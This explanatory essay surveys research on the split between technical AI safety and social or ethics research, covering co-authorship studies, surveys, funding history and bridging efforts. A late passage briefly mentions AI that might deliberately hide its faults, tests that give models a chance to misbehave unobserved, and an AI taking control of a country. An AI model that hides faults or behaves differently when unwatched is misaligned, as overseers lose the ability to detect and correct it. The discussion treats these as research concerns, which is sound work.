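The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published a one-page letter in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). At the time, AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda behind this spending could not answer the critical questions, and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI.

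The claim is too strong if taken literally. When researchers gave the American health algorithm a better training target, most of its measured bias disappeared. In simulation, Uber's rewritten driving software avoided the crash that had killed a pedestrian. Engineers made both repairs, although someone had to look beyond the health algorithm to find its fault. Lazar has since made a milder claim. According to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he told a workshop that the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

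Some technical researchers agree with the milder claim. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a post on an alignment research forum, the AI researcher Critch (2024) describes the wish for a research area that is sure to help humanity however other people apply it, so that those working in it need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. Critch argues that no area, including technical alignment, offers this guarantee. For example, a company could use a method for making models obey their owners to build a safer product or a more obedient weapon.

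Other safety researchers would reply that social arrangements cannot contain a model that can outwit the people in them. That is a good reason to study models, but it doesn't explain why researchers who study models rarely work with those who study social arrangements.

### How the safety community formed

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, partly attribute this separation to the field's origins. They describe a community that began to form in the early 2000s around the risk of human extinction and the related ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.

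The AI safety community has its own ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examine its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job building language models. In her spare time, she uses the same forums to read papers about making those models safer. She could do all of this without working with a sociologist.

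Much more money arrived in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried financed the Future Fund through the charitable arm of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund supported organisations, individuals, research and media projects, many of which enlarged the community and spread its ideas. It closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community's influence kept growing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about extinction escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

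This history explains how certain ideas spread, but not whether they are true. A forecast funded by a cryptocurrency fortune can still be correct. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, so they cannot show that safety researchers are more insular than their critics.

### How broad safety research already is

One reply to this portrait is that it leaves out most of the field. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for machine learning papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", then added more by following references from influential papers. From 2,783 candidates, they kept 383 that cited the need for safe AI as part of their motivation and had lessons beyond a single application.

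Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight categories. The largest dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples. Papers that directly discussed extinction fell into the smallest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that presenting it as a project about extinction drives away people who could contribute.

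Both accounts can be right because they cover different material. The review left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe exchanges ideas, and its search ended in November 2023. The studies in the review also address a wide range of risks but do not use a similarly wide range of methods. The researchers most often designed an algorithm and tested it, and their work mostly did not involve studying people.

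*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can interpret, poor benchmarks, weak governance and misuse. But ethics researchers often involve affected people in the research or design, and these participatory methods are almost absent from the safety papers. Meanwhile, ethics researchers had not taken up some newer technical methods, such as monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

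Safety and ethics researchers may both study how to explain a model's behaviour, but with different aims. Safety researchers mostly want to prevent failures, while ethics researchers more often want to help people challenge a decision or hold someone responsible after a failure. A tool that shows an engineer which part of a network is active would serve the first aim but be of little use to someone challenging a bank's refusal of a loan.

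The two groups' language has grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. This may reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may also be making all papers sound similar. They worked from titles and abstracts, so the comparison probably missed some methods that appear only in the full papers, and one of them did all the classifying.

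### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure the separation between safety and ethics researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, using keyword lists and then a language model. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers and analysed the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

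Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of ties between co-authors were within one camp, significantly more than expected by chance. They also looked at the chains of co-authors that connect the camps. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana is two steps from Chloe. For comparison, they kept every tie in place but shuffled the authors' labels at random.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
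|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains between camps that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains between camps that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few researchers link the two camps, but a randomly shuffled version of the network depends on a few researchers almost as heavily, largely because some people write with many co-authors whatever the topic. Better evidence of separation is that fewer safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other than chance would predict. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within the ethics camp were that close, so ethics researchers were, on this measure, slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

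The labels are also crude. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, but a single paper with keywords from both lists was enough to give an author one. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these authors' ties, so 83.1 per cent may overstate the separation. The line between safety and ethics also does not match the one between technical and social research. Someone who proves theorems about fairness counts as an ethics researcher here, even if she has never interviewed anyone. The study shows a division by topic, so learning about researchers' methods requires asking them directly.

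### What researchers think of studying people

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them about "human research", meaning any study that collects data directly from people. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers all said they would value doing more of it. Sociotechnical researchers did the most and wanted the most, while technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines.

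The survey also described four risks: programmers losing their skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions about people, and human extinction. For each, participants rated how useful several methods would be. For extinction, the methods included running computer tests for signs of misaligned values and interviewing teams whose powerful AI systems had behaved in worrying ways.

For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people about 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives on a five-point scale. Bo and colleagues' statistical model implies a preference of 0.42 points among technical researchers. For a serious future risk such as extinction, that preference falls to 0.09 points. Technical researchers saw little advantage in these methods for the danger that many safety researchers consider most important, though they did not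 reject them.

Participants said that lack of time had held them back most, followed by lack of money. After losing a grant, one interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research. A technical researcher avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Few survey participants reported such career pressures, but these pressures can be decisive for a junior researcher who depends on one supervisor.

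The sample probably makes the field look more open to social research than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which aims to bring the two communities together. About 71 per cent of participants worked in academia, and more than 90 per cent worked in North America or Europe. Only seven worked in industry, which trains the leading models. People who see no point in human research had little reason to answer an unpaid survey about it. Bo and colleagues expect the real difference between disciplines to be larger.

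### The case against relying on social research

Technical researchers have doubts partly out of habit, but also because studying people is slow and AI is changing quickly. METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It has found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a study that takes 18 months from design to publication would span five doublings. If it began when models could manage one-hour tasks, it would be published when they could manage 32-hour tasks.

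How quickly a study goes out of date depends on its subject. An estimate of how much a particular model helps beginners in a laboratory is soon outdated. Bainbridge's account of why people struggle to supervise reliable machines is more than 40 years old, but it still fits programmers approving an AI agent's commands. Benchmarks also go out of date, when models score near the maximum or their training data includes the answers. Some studies of people can be quick, too. Anthropic tested more than a thousand people in one session each, and a developer could repeat that design with every new model.

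Speed remains a serious problem for research on slow effects, because researchers can't learn in a month what a year of daily use of an AI product does to a doctor's skill or a lonely person's friendships. A developer may lose customers if it waits for the answer, but releasing the product without it means experimenting on the public. Social researchers can reduce the delay, though not remove it, by measuring people's skills and habits before a product arrives.

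Critics also complain that human studies are badly controlled. In Bo and colleagues' interviews, a governance researcher called existing randomised trials of people using AI "really methodologically poorly designed". A sociotechnical researcher said that some human studies used methods that could not answer their research questions. This criticism is fair for parts of the literature. For example, the four-week ChatGPT experiment had no group without a chatbot.

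Better-designed studies, such as the novice biology trial, can fix much of this. But researchers do not always need a control group. Fieldworkers in Thailand only had to visit the clinics and talk to the nurses to learn that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Finding out how often this happened, or whether a new procedure stopped it, would require counting and comparison. Benchmarks, the technical alternative, have weaknesses of their own, as Bean and colleagues' review showed.

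Badly done human studies can also do harm by giving a product unearned credibility. Bo and colleagues call this "human-washing" and warn that it could spread if conferences or regulators required human studies without helping researchers do them well. A developer could then meet the requirement by asking twenty volunteers whether they liked a safeguard, without finding out whether it worked.

A deeper objection is that researchers have no cases of the gravest risks to study. Sociologists could study the *Challenger* disaster because it had already happened and NASA had kept records. No AI has taken control of a country, and researchers who wait for an example will be too late. Lessons from other accidents may not carry over either, because an AI might deliberately hide its faults, unlike the O-rings that failed on *Challenger*.

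Technical researchers also have too few cases to study, so they create artificial ones. They might give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved and record what it does. Social researchers can test the human side of a safeguard in a similar way, by hiding a dangerous request among ordinary ones or rehearsing an emergency shutdown. They can also study near misses, several of which AI companies disclosed in 2026. These methods can show whether staff notice a warning and whether anyone has the authority to act on it, but not what goals or capabilities a future model will have. The objection holds on that point, and social researchers have to take their assumptions about the model from technical work.

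Engineers also consider many findings from social research too general to build on, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but an engineer can't learn from it what to change in a model's design or training. The objection applies to much sociotechnical writing, including studies that describe a problem well and end with a recommendation to consider the wider context.

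The findings that did lead to technical changes were more specific. Obermeyer and colleagues named the faulty target in the health algorithm and tested a replacement. Members of the public proposed a rule on disability rights that Anthropic could add to Claude's constitution almost unchanged. A researcher who wants to influence engineers could state which part of the system should change and what result would show that the change had worked. Not every finding should take this form, because an engineer who finds one too vague may be the wrong reader for it. If doctors have no time to check an AI's drafts, for example, the useful instruction is for the hospital's managers.

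### Would social scientists help more outside research?

Someone could accept all these replies and still think social scientists should do something other than research. Several of the failures in this field happened even though the relevant knowledge was available. The National Coal Board had the Tavistock team's findings, and Uber could have read decades of research on inattentive operators. Another study would probably have made no difference in either case. On this view, a sociologist would do more good by investigating accidents, drafting rules on incident reports, or sitting on the committee that decides whether to release a model.

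*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this argument. It examines two attempts to connect researchers with the US government and finds that influence depended much more on building relationships than on simplifying the language of findings, though people often urge social researchers to "translate" their work for policymakers as if that were enough. Someone who already works with an official can answer a question in the week the official has to decide, whereas a journal article may arrive a year later.

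But the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had found that a job inside an institution does not guarantee influence. Officials and committees also need evidence, and one person interviewed by Bo and colleagues said that the studies needed for AI policy did not yet exist. Nobody knew how many dangerous commands people would approve until Anthropic counted them. The argument for leaving research is therefore stronger where organisations have ignored a well-established finding than where a new product raises questions that nobody has studied.

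### Attempts to bring the two groups together

Some researchers have tried to close the gap by meeting in person. On 16 and 17 November 2023, Stanford University and the Australian National University held a workshop for AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford HAI's report, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), describes the event as an effort to direct AI safety toward reducing both present and future harms. One participant, Rishi Bommasani, suggested that developers would have to reveal more about how they build models before anyone could judge where the public should have a say.

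The workshop produced the report and plans for further events, and it helped to popularise the term "sociotechnical AI safety" without establishing an agreed meaning for it. More than two years later, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded work under that label from their comparison, partly because it was unclear what the label covered or how the work differed from existing safety research. There seems to be no public record of a developer changing a model or a test because of the workshop.

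Another group, whose members have quite different concerns, jointly wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* in 2024 (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). The group includes Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project. It also includes David Krueger, who helped write the paper by Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, and Julian Michael, who led one of the experiments on debate.

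The paper acknowledges that differences over priorities and solutions have caused conflict between technical and social researchers, but it finds that the two camps largely want the same outcomes. It proposes research areas that treat AI as part of a larger system of people and technology. To write this agenda, members of both camps had to agree on questions worth studying, which is more than most shared conferences achieve. It is harder to tell whether the agenda led anyone to take up those questions, because some of the people who wrote it were already working on related problems and might have published their later papers anyway.

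IASEAI's conferences bring technical and social researchers together every year. Some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees valued them, but one said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year", and another said that the safety groups had the money and the presence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for meetings where groups gather in the same place but don't share their problems. They recommend working together on a specific problem instead. For example, technical researchers could look inside a model for the cause of a bias that social researchers had documented in a welfare office.

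The US government tried a more formal arrangement in 2024, when NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It brought together companies, academics, government researchers and civil society organisations to support NIST's new AI Safety Institute. The consortium's listed tasks were mostly technical, such as guidelines for testing models' abilities and marking AI-generated content. The National AI Advisory Committee's *Findings & Recommendations: AI Safety* (2024) soon called for assessments of the organisations and institutions around AI as well as of its engineering, citing Chernobyl and the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge. In September, participants in the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) asked the institute to include sociotechnical perspectives when it evaluated models.

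Oduro and colleagues conclude from two cases, one of them the consortium, that relationships matter more than simplified findings. They recommend that researchers use existing routes into government, which many academics do not know about. In 2025, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to security and competitiveness. NIST has continued to develop tests that involve people, including ARIA, but no public record seems to link a change in those tests to the consortium's social researchers. However, the online posting of the joint agenda now lists its first author, Samuel Curtis, as a member of the renamed centre.
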